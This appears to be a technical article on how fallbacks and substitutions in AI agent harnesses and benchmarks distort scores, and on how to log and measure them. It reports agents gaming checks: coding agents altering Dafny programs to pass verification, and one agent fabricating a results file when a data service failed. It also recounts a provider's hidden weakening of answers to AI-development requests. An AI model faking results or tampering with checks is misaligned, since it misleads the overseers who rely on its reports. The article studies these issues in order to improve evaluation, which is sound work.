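| Random choice from ten | 0.10 | 88% | 71% |
| Random choice from four | 0.25 | 71% | 29% |
| Left out | p | 0% | 0% |

Guessing hides more when the model is weak, and weak models also produce unreadable answers most often. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often a pattern-matching scorer failed to find an answer. On MMLU-Pro, the rate was 1.3 percent for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 but 47.4 percent for the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3. If the scorer guessed among ten options each time it failed, it would add nearly 5 points to the Llama model's score by chance. The small model EuroLLM 1.7B gave unreadable answers to 97.6 percent of the questions in the science test ARC-Challenge. Guessing among four options would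 give it a score of about 25 percent, and a reader would conclude that it knew no science, even though the scorer had extracted almost none of its answers.

Random guessing now has little effect on the strongest models' MMLU-Pro scores. According to Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* leaderboard, the top score was 92.38 percent on September 1, 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated.

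Marking unreadable answers wrong keeps the loss visible, but it can make a fault in the scorer look like a fault in the model. In *Learning to Look* (2026), a pretrained model scored only 0.089 on MMMU because the evaluation harness could not parse most of its step-by-step answers. When the researchers applied a better sequence of extraction rules to the same saved outputs, the score rose to 0.551. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 0.25, so the much lower first score was a sign that the scorer was broken. A scorer that guessed whenever it could not parse an answer would have hidden that sign. If the parsed answers were right as often as the rest, the harness missed about 84 percent of the answers, and guessing on those would have raised the score to about 0.30, which is plausible for a weak model.

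The extraction rule can affect a score more than the choice of model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored one fixed set of outputs with three plausible extraction rules and got results from 54.59 to 90.37 percent. In another of its tests, the scorer compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of the reply instead of reading the model's text. With a chat template, that was apparently the wrong position to check. The score was 21.10 percent, close to chance, and no error appeared.

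Awarding partial credit is a less noisy form of guessing. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tested whether models can answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. It scored each invalid output 0.25, on the grounds that the unusual prompts, not the models, had probably caused it. The paper also reports every experiment with those outputs marked wrong, and its conclusions hold either way.

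Leaving answers out is easy to defend when there are few of them. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that its parser failed on 1.3 percent of a sample of 500 responses, and excluded such responses from its accuracy figures. The paper's stated reason is that these are genuine failures of the model, such as contradictory answers or endless repetition, but that is a reason to count them as wrong.

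*EgoDyn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about vehicle motion, calculated that excluding unreadable outputs would have added nothing to most models' scores and at most 3.2 points to any. The effect can be much larger. In *HG-Bench* (2026), a test of locating handwritten answers on homework pages, nearly half of one model's outputs were unreadable. That model scored 52.65 on a measure of finding the answers but 21.22 on a combined score that counts unreadable outputs as zero.

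Reporting unreadable answers as a separate category avoids choosing a value for them. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models know how widely a cultural norm applies, first looks for a labeled answer and then searches the whole response for keywords. If both fail, it tries a more permissive set of patterns. It then asks the worst-affected models again and records whatever remains as UNKNOWN. Seventeen of the 21 models had no unreadable responses, so the category affects only four. The keyword search is the weaker part, because it can misread a response that uses the word "universal" to explain why a norm isn't universal.

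When a language model does the grading, its verdicts need parsing too. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, rechecked all 486,620 replies from its judge model and found that fewer than 0.01 percent had needed the fallback, a more tolerant parser, which is too few to have affected the results.

### Environments that make the move

When an agent takes an invalid action in a game or simulation, the environment has to do something, such as choose a move for the agent, skip the turn or declare the game lost.

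In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) gave six models positions from the board game Ludo and asked which piece to move. They explained the rules but did not list the legal moves. If a model chose an illegal move, the harness played a random legal one so play could continue. A player has at most four pieces, so a random choice will often be a good one.

Jain and Kumar kept this from inflating their results by recording illegal moves before the substitution and calculating each model's tendencies from its valid moves only. Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat made illegal moves less than 1 percent of the time, but Qwen-2.5-7B did so about 40 percent of the time. Excluding illegal moves also shrinks the sample. In one category, all of Qwen-2.5-7B's valid moves agreed with a game-tree search, but 60 percent of its moves were illegal. Each category had 40 positions, so the perfect agreement is presumably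 based on only 16 moves.

A fixed default can keep errors out of the record. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which language model agents played four games against each other. In one, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, each player chose whether to cooperate with or defect against each opponent over several rounds. If a player's choice was invalid, the environment replaced it with "cooperate," and the game recorded no errors in 7,556 matches. In the final stage, the other three games had at least one error in 8.5 percent of matches for Colonel Blotto, a game of allocating troops, 38.6 percent for the word game Codenames, and 50.3 percent for the deception game Secret Mafia.

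The default also affects the other players' scores. Two players who cooperate earn 3 points each, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with none. An agent whose output is broken cooperates every time by default, so an opponent earns 5 points whenever it defects against that agent.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the zero error rate in the prisoner's dilemma is partly an artifact of the default, yet they class the game's ranking as one of the two most reliable. They call a ranking unreliable only if the error rate is above roughly 30 percent and matches end before half their expected length. The prisoner's dilemma can't meet the first condition, because the environment sets its error rate to zero by design. The organizers saved the text of every invalid action, so it should be possible to count them.

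In Secret Mafia, the environment silently corrects some invalid actions and eliminates players for others. The top-ranked smaller model made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them. The model's rank may depend as much on outlasting opponents that made errors as on skill at deception.

Some environments respond to an invalid action by doing nothing. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) describes two common test environments that work this way. ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, returns "Nothing happens." The paper's version of WebShop, a simulated online store, returns "Invalid action!" and stores the specific reason separately. The model can see these replies, so it can correct itself. But the usual success rate doesn't show whether an agent failed because it planned badly or because it spent its turns on commands the environment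 couldn't execute. The paper therefore reports the share of invalid actions as a separate measure.

The strictest rule is to count an invalid move as a loss. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) does this for xiangqi (Chinese chess) and publishes each model's forfeit rate. Qwen 3.7 Max won more games than most models in the "sighted" setting, yet it forfeited 25.5 percent of its games through an invalid or missing move. In a setting with restricted observation, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 each forfeited 93.8 percent. Readers can see from these rates that a win rate near zero in that setting is weak evidence of how well those two models play xiangqi.

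### Runs that drop out

An evaluation can also lose whole runs to timeouts, outages and blocked requests. In the MINDGAMES competition, the organizers discarded and did not log any game in which an agent timed out. A slow agent probably times out most often in long games, so the remaining games may not be a fair sample of its play.

*Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026), which used language models to question and grade agents in finance, healthcare and programming, handled most such failures more openly. It logged 414 failures in the evaluation system itself, including 220 replies blocked by a content policy and 187 that were not valid JSON. The system retried these calls or sent them elsewhere, and did not count them against the agent. Three of the 50 planned configurations never finished because a provider stayed unavailable, and Bousetouane excluded them from the results. The paper's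 claim that it lost no completed configurations to provider problems is true, but it leaves out those three.

Dropped cases also affect the comparisons in Trace2Policy. Zha and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy over only the cases for which it returned a valid response. GLM-5 skipped about a quarter of its cases because its API was unstable, and it had the highest accuracy of the five models that used the refined rules, at 84.5 percent. If it skipped a quarter of the cases in that test, its accuracy over all of them could be anywhere from 63 percent, if all the missing cases were wrong, to 88 percent, if they were all right. The next two models scored 80.2 and 79.6 percent, so GLM-5 might not be the most accurate over all the cases.

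Bounds like these are easy to calculate and don't require assuming why the data is missing. *AMEL* (2026), a study of whether earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's yes-or-no judgments, used them for the 7.09 percent of its responses that it could not parse. These responses were spread unevenly across the experimental conditions, so dropping them could have biased the result. The study filled in all of them in the way most favorable to its finding, and then in the least favorable way. The effect had the same direction in both cases, but its size changed.

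## Recording each fallback and showing it to operators, users and the model

Zha and colleagues could count the failed model calls in their experiment only because each one happened to leave a distinct reason string. To avoid relying on luck, a builder can have the harness record every fallback. The code that makes the substitution should write the record, because it has the failed request, the error and the replacement, while later code usually has only the replacement.

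### The fallback event

| Field | What to record | What an engineer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| `requested` | The tool and arguments as the model wrote them | Whether the model chose the tool that ran |
| `ran` | The tool, action or data source used instead | Which substitute produced the result |
| `trigger` | A short code from a fixed list, such as `timeout` | How often each cause occurs |
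| `layer` | The part of the harness that made the switch | Which code to look at |
| `error_text` | The original error message, unedited | Why this particular call failed |
| `attempt` | 1 for the primary path, 2 for the first substitute, and so on | How far down a chain of fallbacks the agent went |
| `model_requested`, `model_served` | Both model names | Whether another model answered |
| `model_told` | What the model's input included about the failure | Whether the model could have warned the user |
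| `user_notice` | The notice shown to the user, if any | Whether the user knew |

For the refund question about order 5512, the record would look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T14:07:32Z",
  "trace_id": "c81f04",
  "agent": "support",
  "layer": "tool_name",
  "requested": {"tool": "get_refund_status", "arguments": {"order": "5512"}},
  "ran": {"tool": "web_search", "arguments": {"query": "refund status order 5512"}},
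  "trigger": "unknown_tool",
  "error_text": "No tool named get_refund_status",
  "attempt": 2,
  "model_requested": "main-model",
  "model_served": "main-model",
  "model_told": null,
  "user_notice": null
}
```

The two model names match because the harness replaced a tool and kept the model. The two null values at the end mean that the model and the customer both received search results with no explanation, which made the failure silent.

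An operator needs both the fallback rate and the cause from these records, because the same rate can require different fixes. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 questions a day and a fallback answers 60 of them, a rate of 3 percent. If 55 of the 60 records have `get_refund_status` under `requested`, the model is evidently calling a tool that doesn't exist, and the builder can add one with that name or improve the description of `get_order`. If the 55 are timeouts, someone needs to check the database.

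The `error_text` field can contain customer data, such as an address in a rejected query. A builder can keep the text in a store with tighter access and leave the short code in the main log. The `user_notice` field should hold the words that appeared on the user's screen, not an instruction telling the model to mention old data, since the model may ignore the instruction.

Some fallbacks run without a failed call to trigger them. After several timeouts, for example, a wrapper might stop calling `get_order` for ten minutes and read last night's copy directly. If the harness records only failed calls, the log will be empty for those ten minutes even though every answer came from the copy. The harness therefore needs to record each decision to skip the primary tool, with a trigger such as `primary_skipped`.

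### How the Claude API records a change of model

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a working record of this kind. Several Claude models run with classifiers, automated checks that can decline a request, for example because it could help with a cyberattack. Developers can have the API retry a declined request on another model. The response then names the model that answered and includes a marker showing which model declined, which one took over, and the refusal category. A separate list records every attempt.

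The record was less complete at first. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, the launch-day guide by Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), describes a marker with no field for the cause. If a classifier declined a streamed request before any output, the API sent no fallback event. The current version includes the cause and puts a marker at the start of such a stream.

For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API sends later turns straight to the fallback model, and those turns have no marker. Suppose a classifier declines the third turn of a ten-turn conversation and Claude Opus 4.8 answers from then on. Only the third turn has a marker, so counting markers gives a fallback rate of 10 percent, but Opus wrote 80 percent of the replies. The list of attempts shows the fallback on all eight turns, so Bricken and colleagues tell developers to build their statistics from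 that list and not from the model they requested.

A refusal also arrives as a successful HTTP response, so monitoring based on error rates misses it. Anthropic advises developers to log one event for each refusal and another for each response from a fallback model, and to alert on the gap between the two counts. The remembered choices can distort this gap. Suppose there are 50 refusals, and 10 of them go unanswered because the fallback model has reached its rate limit. If 10 later turns go straight to the fallback model, both counts are 50 and the alert does not fire. Giving those turns their own trigger code fixes the problem.

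Systems with several agents need the agent's name in each record. When one agent in a session gets a refusal, only that agent moves to the fallback model, and the others stay on Fable 5.

Evaluators face the same issue. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the Inspect documentation, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, which looks like a genuine failure. With a fallback turned on, the task may succeed, but the score then partly reflects another model's work. Inspect records the requested and serving models for each call and counts the fallbacks in each test sample, so an evaluator can identify the affected samples. It can also turn refusals into errors, but an agent running in the same process as Inspect can suppress these errors if its code catches every exception around its model calls.

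### What OpenTelemetry covers

Many teams already send traces to a monitoring product through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data that programs emit about their own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation such as a model call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines standard field names for model calls and tool runs. The April 2026 text covers about half of the fallback event:

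| Fallback event | OpenTelemetry field | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tool the model requested | `gen_ai.output.messages` | Off by default |
| Tool that ran | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Arguments are off by default |
| Trigger and error text | `error.type` and the span's status | A substitute that succeeds has no error to report |
| Models requested and served | `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` | The names can differ without a fallback |
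| What the model was told | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Off by default |
| Layer, attempt number, user notice | None | No standard field |

In the refund case, a trace with the default settings would contain a normal model call followed by an `execute_tool web_search` span with no error. The name `get_refund_status` would appear only in the model's output messages, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default because they are often large and may contain private information. That is reasonable, but it also removes the only sign of the substitution. A separate event can record the requested tool's name without the rest of the conversation.

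Comparing the two model fields to detect a change of model gives both false positives and false negatives. In one example from the conventions, the requested model is `gpt-4` and the response model is `gpt-4-0613`, which is the full version name of the same model. If the harness reacts to an overload by sending a new request to a cheaper model, that request gets its own span, in which the two names match, and no standard field connects it to the failed request.

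The generative AI fields are still under development, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* links to a new repository for the current text. In August 2026, TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for model traffic, described the schema as unreleased and still changing. Builders can already attach the missing fields to spans under custom names. Defining those names in one place would make them easier to replace if standard ones arrive.

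### Telling the model what failed

The model needs enough information about a failure to decide whether to repeat the call, change it, or stop and tell the user. Woo and colleagues cite an audit of servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The servers' error fields flagged 18 of 21 induced failures but never gave a cause or a remedy.

Their own experiments tested whether an error message's place in the conversation matters. In the first, they combined 60 invented scenarios with three kinds of error (temporary, correctable and permanent) and delivered each error in four ways, for a total of 720 conversations per model. The error either stayed in the tool result or moved into a note added to the user's message, with the failed call deleted. They tested both versions with and without a sentence of guidance, such as advice that the failure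 was temporary and a retry should work.

Most of the six models rarely retried after a temporary error in the tool result. When the error was moved into a note, the same models almost always chose correctly in cases that called for a retry or a corrected call. But without guidance, the move made two models worse at stopping when no retry could help.

The note caused a more serious problem for Llama-3.1-8B. Once the failed call was gone from the conversation, the model kept calling tools after errors it couldn't fix, even with guidance. It stopped in 0 of 60 cases even with an explicit order not to call any tool again. When Woo and colleagues put the guidance in a new user message after the failed exchange, it stopped in 59 of 60.

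A second experiment, with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, compared these forms directly:

| Form | Failed call and its result | Where the guidance appears | Llama-3.3-70B stops when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Kept | No guidance | 95% |
| Failed exchange deleted | Deleted | In a note at the end of the earlier user message | 2% |
| New message | Kept | In a note in a new user message after the failure | 100% |

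The software writes the new message, but the model receives it in the user's role. Excluding the two Llama models that had trouble stopping, the last two forms differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on average. Keeping the failed call therefore mainly protects against a severe failure in some models. Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse with the new message than with deletion.

Woo and colleagues also inserted errors into recordings of real coding sessions. The new message raised the share of correct next actions by 34.4 percentage points compared with leaving the error in the tool result, but only to 55.6 and 57.8 percent for the two models tested. The recordings came from only six sessions.

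The guidance states the correct action, so these results measure how well models follow advice, not how well they diagnose faults. Someone must still identify the kind of error. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with planted tool failures, automatic rules gave the right guidance for 29.8 percent of visible errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9 percent, and none for the rest. Turning on the new message still raised the pass rate on those errors by 14.2 points for the 7–8B models and 10.5 points for the 32–70B models. A program given the exact kind of every planted fault raised it by a further 16.8 and 18.5 points, although it put its guidance in the tool result, the weaker position. Identifying the cause may therefore matter more than where the message goes, and the tool wrapper is often the only code with that information. On another benchmark, Loud/Quiet, neither method produced a measurable gain.

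In a small test with a coding agent, a data service refused access, so the agent could not complete its task honestly. With the new message, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 7 runs and wrote a file of made-up results in the other 5. The test used only two models and six tasks, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but changing how the error reached the model was enough to make the agent report the failure instead of making up results.

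In the support agent, a `get_order` timeout could produce a new message saying that the order lookup failed temporarily and is safe to repeat. An `issue_refund` timeout should not carry that advice, because repeating the call could refund the customer twice. Woo and colleagues did not test failures that the harness covers with a substitute result, but when `web_search` runs in place of an order lookup, the result should at least include a line saying that it contains nothing from the order record.

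Messages like these are missing from the trace if they are visible only to the software that calls the model. In Woo and colleagues' system, the new message appears only in the rewritten request, not in the agent's own history. Their software therefore uses a response header to report each failure it detects and whether it changed the conversation. The `model_told` field serves the same purpose.

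### Telling the user

The user needs to know how the fallback affects the answer. A shop customer who reads "I couldn't open your order, so this is general information about refunds" knows to keep asking. A message that the agent used `web_search` is less useful, because the customer doesn't know which tool should have run. If the harness adds the notice itself, the customer sees it even when the model doesn't mention the problem.

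A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how users may react when a provider omits such a notice. Anthropic released the model on June 9 with limits on certain uses. Fortune (2026) reported that day that the company would block risky requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that its less powerful Claude Opus 4.8 would answer most of them instead. Users saw a notice when this happened.

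According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 itself answered requests about developing frontier AI models, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less effective and did not tell the user. This could affect, for example, someone who asked for help with infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety and capabilities.

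Comparing model names would not have revealed this, since Fable 5 was both the model requested and the model that replied. An evaluator measuring the model's skill at AI research could have reported a score that was too low and been unable to detect the error from the logs. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, but that is an average over all users, and the affected requests would have come mostly from people who build AI systems.

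Anthropic gave two reasons for the policy. First, it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms, which restrict the use of Claude to build competing models. Second, hiding the limits let it release them quickly with few false alarms. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses, and that a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target.

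This argument has some merit, because attackers can learn from a notice which of their attempts failed. But hiding the limit makes each false alarm worse, because a researcher who doesn't see a notice may spend days looking for a fault in their own code instead of rephrasing the question or using another model.

The critics also had different complaints. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected to losing access without being told. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the case that AI safety was a cover for monopoly. A notice addresses Lambert's complaint but does little about the other two.

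Anthropic reversed the hidden part within about a day. It told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It promised that flagged requests about frontier AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like other flagged requests, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new checks. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

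Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how model switching currently works for Fable 5 and 5.1. In Anthropic's own apps, a notice tells the user that the model has switched, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. Users can turn switching off, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation. The checks that trigger a switch cover everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so an agent can change models because of text the user didn't write. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same notices for Opus 5 and 5.5, but requests that try to extract those models' internal reasoning get no substitute answer.

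Visible interventions can still inconvenience users. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests among models said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic has since reduced their number. It reported that an August 2026 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own tests, and Axios reported in September that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

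These notices appear only in Anthropic's own products. On the API, a blocked request returns a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. With a fallback, the response identifies the model that answered, but the developer controls what the customer sees. If a shop displays only the text of the reply, its customers will get answers from Opus 4.8 with no notice.

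## Measuring how much of the result the fallback produces

Once the harness records its fallbacks, an evaluator can calculate how much of an agent's score came from them. Most of the measures need only the ordinary test run, but one needs an extra run in which every task uses the fallback.

### Six measures

Suppose the shop's support agent answers 200 test questions. The model's own choices produce 170 of the answers, and a fallback such as `web_search` produces the other 30. An older version of the agent got 140 of the same questions right.

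| Measure | How to compute it | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| First-choice validity | Share of tasks in which the harness could run the model's first output without a retry or repair | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| Fallback rate | Share of tasks in which a fallback produced the result | 30 / 200 = 15% |
| Primary-path score | Share correct among tasks with no fallback | 153 / 170 = 90% |
| Rescue rate | Share correct among tasks in which a fallback produced the result | 12 / 30 = 40% |
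| Fallback-only score | Share correct when every task takes the fallback | 50 / 200 = 25% |
| Gain without fallback cases | Lead over the older version on tasks with no fallback | (153 − 129) / 170 = 14 points |

The agent scores 165 out of 200, or 82.5 percent. The fallback contributes 12 of those answers, or 6 points.

First-choice validity is 75 percent rather than 85 because in 20 tasks the model's first call was invalid and a retry fixed it. An evaluator can compute this rate only if the harness keeps the model's raw outputs.

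The rescue rate and the fallback-only score both measure the fallback's accuracy, but on different tasks. The rescue rate is the d in the earlier formula for how much of a loss a default hides. The fallback-only score covers all 200 tasks, so it estimates what the agent would score if its model stopped working altogether.

An evaluator can calculate the gain without fallback cases in two ways. The table excludes the 30 fallback tasks for both agents, which gives a gain of 14 points. An evaluator could instead keep all 200 tasks and count the new agent's fallback answers as wrong. The new agent then has 153 right answers against the older agent's 140, a gain of 6.5 points. Because the results differ this much, a published figure needs a note on which method it uses.

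### SEVerA's fallback figures

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these measures for a system in which a language model writes agent programs. Whenever one of these programs calls a model, the output must meet a formal condition that code can check. If the output fails, the harness calls the model again with the failed checks in the prompt. After five failures, it runs a fallback. A program verifier has already proved that the fallback always meets the condition, but an output can meet the condition without solving the task.

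Two of the benchmarks use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove a program meets its specification. The verifier often needs annotations, such as facts that stay true on every pass through a loop, and the agent's task is to add them. Agents have cheated on this task by changing the program itself, so the condition requires the output to differ from the input only in its annotations. The fallback returns the program unchanged.

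The τ²-bench tasks are customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow company policy, and GSM-Symbolic asks for formulas that solve grade-school word problems.

| Benchmark | Fallback rate | Fallback-only accuracy | Gain over the best baseline | Gain without fallback cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 5.1% | 5.1% | 10.1 points | 8.1 points |
| DafnyBench | 7.9% | 29.3% | 7.5 points | 5.9 points |
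| τ²-bench Retail | 15.6% | 5.2% | 11.4 points | 10.6 points |
| τ²-bench Airline | 21.6% | 5.4% | 13.2 points | 9.7 points |
| GSM-Symbolic | 2.1% | 0.0% | 21.3 points | 21.3 points |

The fallback returns the input program unchanged, and it scores 29.3 percent on DafnyBench because some of the programs already verify. The useful range of scores therefore starts there. SEVerA scored 89.1 percent and the best baseline scored 81.6 percent. If both passed every program that needed no work, SEVerA solved about 85 percent of the rest and the baseline about 74 percent.

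Banerjee and colleagues argue that most of the gain comes from better agent programs, because the conditions rule out shortcuts while the system is writing the programs. The last column supports this on four of the five benchmarks. On Airline, a quarter of the gain disappears without the fallback cases, but the test set had only 38 conversations, so the full gain of 13.2 points is five conversations and the quarter that disappears is about one.

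The HumanEvalDafny percentages fit a test set of 99 programs, of which SEVerA verified 96 and the baseline 86. The fallback ran on five. Without the fallback cases, SEVerA's lead shrinks from ten programs to eight, as would happen if fallback answers were counted as wrong. In that case, the fallback rescued two of its five programs, or 40 percent, although its fallback-only score on the whole set is just 5.1 percent. The same calculation for DafnyBench gives a rescue rate of about 20 percent, below the fallback-only score of 29.3 percent. A fallback-only score can therefore be well above or well below the rescue rate.

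Retries affect these figures too. When called once, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke the condition on 8.1 percent of the HumanEvalDafny programs. If each attempt failed independently at that rate, five failures in a row would occur on fewer than one in 100,000 programs, but SEVerA used its fallback on about one in 20. This suggests that the model fails repeatedly on a few programs, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differed.

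Telling the model which checks it had failed lowered the fallback rate on HumanEvalDafny from 9.1 to 5.1 percent and raised the share of programs the system verified from 88.8 to 97.0 percent. The share verified rose about twice as much as the fallback rate fell, so the feedback probably also improved answers on programs that never reached the fallback.

### Differences that a final score can miss

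*REASONING COMPILER* (Tang, Priebe and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to speed up the code that runs neural networks. A search program builds a tree of rewritten versions of the code, and the model proposes the next rewrites at each step. If all of its proposals at a step are invalid, the search falls back to its default method, which doesn't use a language model. The researchers also ran the search without any model, and the result approximates what the fallback would score alone.

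The table gives the speedup they found for one layer of Llama-3-8B after the search had evaluated 36 and 600 samples.

| Source of proposals | Fallback rate | Speedup at 36 samples | Speedup at 600 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 7.08× | 11.33× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.08% | 9.68× | 9.81× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.50% | 5.87× | 10.52× |
| DeepSeek-Distill 7B | 17.20% | 4.86× | 11.58× |
| No language model | – | 4.68× | 9.94× |

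At 600 samples, the model with the highest fallback rate has the best result in the table, and Llama 3.3 70B is slightly behind the search with no model. The search keeps the best version it has found, so with enough samples even poor proposals can eventually lead to a good result. At 36 samples, DeepSeek-Distill 7B is barely ahead of the search with no model. Someone who saw only the final speedups could choose DeepSeek-Distill 7B without learning that it produced nothing usable in about one step in six.

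Even this rate understates the invalid proposals, because Tang and colleagues count a fallback only when every proposal at a step is invalid. A model that made one invalid proposal at every step could still have a fallback rate of zero.

Illegal moves in games give a similar measure. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that 78 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Kaggle chess competition came from illegal moves. They had the same model write code to check its moves. When the code rejects a move, the harness prompts the model again with a warning. Their results include the puzzles Rush Hour, in which the player slides cars out of the way, and Peg Jump, in which the player removes pegs by jumping over them.

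| Agent | Rush Hour: legal moves | Rush Hour: reward | Peg Jump: legal moves | Peg Jump: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.17% | 0.688 | 67.97% | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with generated harness | 97.24% | 1.000 | 98.25% | 0.782 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.51% | 1.000 | 60.17% | 0.221 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning | 100% | 1.000 | 77.78% | 0.429 |

The last three agents all have a perfect reward on Rush Hour, although about one in 18 of GPT-5.2's moves was illegal. On Peg Jump, one in every two or three of its moves was illegal, and it scored the lowest of the four. An evaluator who tested only on Rush Hour could have seen a sign of this weakness in the legal-move rate but not in the reward.

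Gemini 2.5 Flash's 98.25 percent valid-move rate with its harness was measured after the harness had rejected some moves and requested others. Its 67.97 percent rate without the harness is probably closer to how often its first choice is valid. The generated code made no illegal moves in separate test games, but the agent that used it still made some in seven of the 16 single-player games, so the rate to report is the one from actual play.

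### Rates per decision and per task

An agent that makes many decisions per task can have a low fallback rate per decision and a much higher one per task. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates people browsing recommended products and films. A small trained policy suggests what to click. A large model takes over when the policy isn't confident enough, and if the large model also fails, the harness picks a valid action at random. The large model took over in about 0.6 percent of decisions, and the harness chose at random in about 0.04 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fallbacks don't dominate their results.

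In one set of 200 runs, the simulated users made about 20 decisions each. If fallbacks occur independently at a rate of 0.6 percent per decision, about 11 percent of such runs would include at least one decision by the large model. An early fallback can also change what the simulated user sees next and so affect later decisions logged as ordinary.

The paper's token counts suggest its definition of a fallback is narrow. The largest experiment used about 10,000 tokens per task. If a task took 20 decisions and the large model handled only 0.6 percent of them, each call would have used nearly 90,000 tokens, far more than its short prompt and screenshot should need. The prompt lists the small policy's suggestions as hints and asks the large model to make the final choice, so the large model probably made many decisions that the paper doesn't count as fallbacks. Comparing the fallback rate with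 the large model's token use is an easy way to catch such a mismatch.

### Fallback cases are harder

Comparing the score on fallback cases with the score on the rest is a misleading way to judge a fallback, because the cases differ. A task usually reaches the fallback because something about it made the primary path fail, and it may be hard for any method.

*D-Mem* (You, Yuan and Cai, 2026) reports enough figures to show the size of this effect. The system answers questions about long conversations. Its primary path searches a database of short notes extracted from the conversation. A model then checks whether the answer is relevant, complete and consistent with the notes. If the answer fails any check, the fallback reads the whole conversation in blocks of 60 messages and collects the facts that bear on the question. The fallback is slower but more accurate.

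On RealTalk, a set of 728 questions about real conversations, GPT-4o mini sent 24.7 percent of the questions to the fallback. The answers to these questions scored 32.8 on F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer. The answers to the other questions scored 41.6, so the fallback looks 8.8 points worse than the primary path.

You et al. also ran all the questions with the fallback off and with it always on. The four scores marked "about" in the table below follow from their published averages, assuming the primary path performs the same in each run.

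| RealTalk questions | Notes only | Full reading | Effect of full reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the fallback (24.7%) | about 24.2 | 32.8 | about +8.6 |
| Not sent (75.3%) | 41.6 | about 43.2 | about +1.6 |
| All | 37.3 | 40.6 | +3.3 |

The fallback raised the score by more than 8 points on the questions where it was used. It looked worse only because those questions would have scored about 24 without it.

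The gap between fallback cases and the rest doesn't show how much the fallback helps either. With Qwen3-235B, fallback cases scored 10.2 points below the rest, a gap similar to GPT-4o mini's. But turning the fallback on raised the overall score only from 35.4 to 35.5, a gain of about 0.3 points on the cases that used it.

You et al. interpret the lower scores as evidence that the check picks out hard questions. For GPT-4o mini, it also picks out questions where the fallback helps more than average. Sending a random quarter of the questions to the fallback should raise the overall score from 37.3 to about 38.1, whereas the check raised it to 39.4.

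Selection also affects the primary-path score, because that score omits the tasks the primary path couldn't handle. If the calculation for HumanEvalDafny is right, SEVerA verified all 94 programs that didn't reach the fallback, and its only three failures were fallback cases. A primary-path score of 100 percent would be accurate but would make the model look better than it is. A gain calculated without fallback cases is fair only if the evaluator treats the same tasks alike for both systems. Dropping the hard tasks from only one system's results would produce a gain even if both systems performed equally well.

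### Running the same cases with the fallback on, off and replaced

The way around the selection problem is to run the same cases under three conditions:

- on, with the agent as built
- off, with the agent reporting that it could not get the result
- replaced, with a different default in the fallback's place

The difference between on and off is what the fallback adds. The replaced condition tests whether this particular fallback matters or any reasonable default would do as well. For the support agent, the evaluator could swap `web_search` for `search_help_pages` and run the 30 fallback questions again:

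| Condition | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On: `web_search` | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Off: report the failure | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Replaced: `search_help_pages` | 13 | 10 | 7 |

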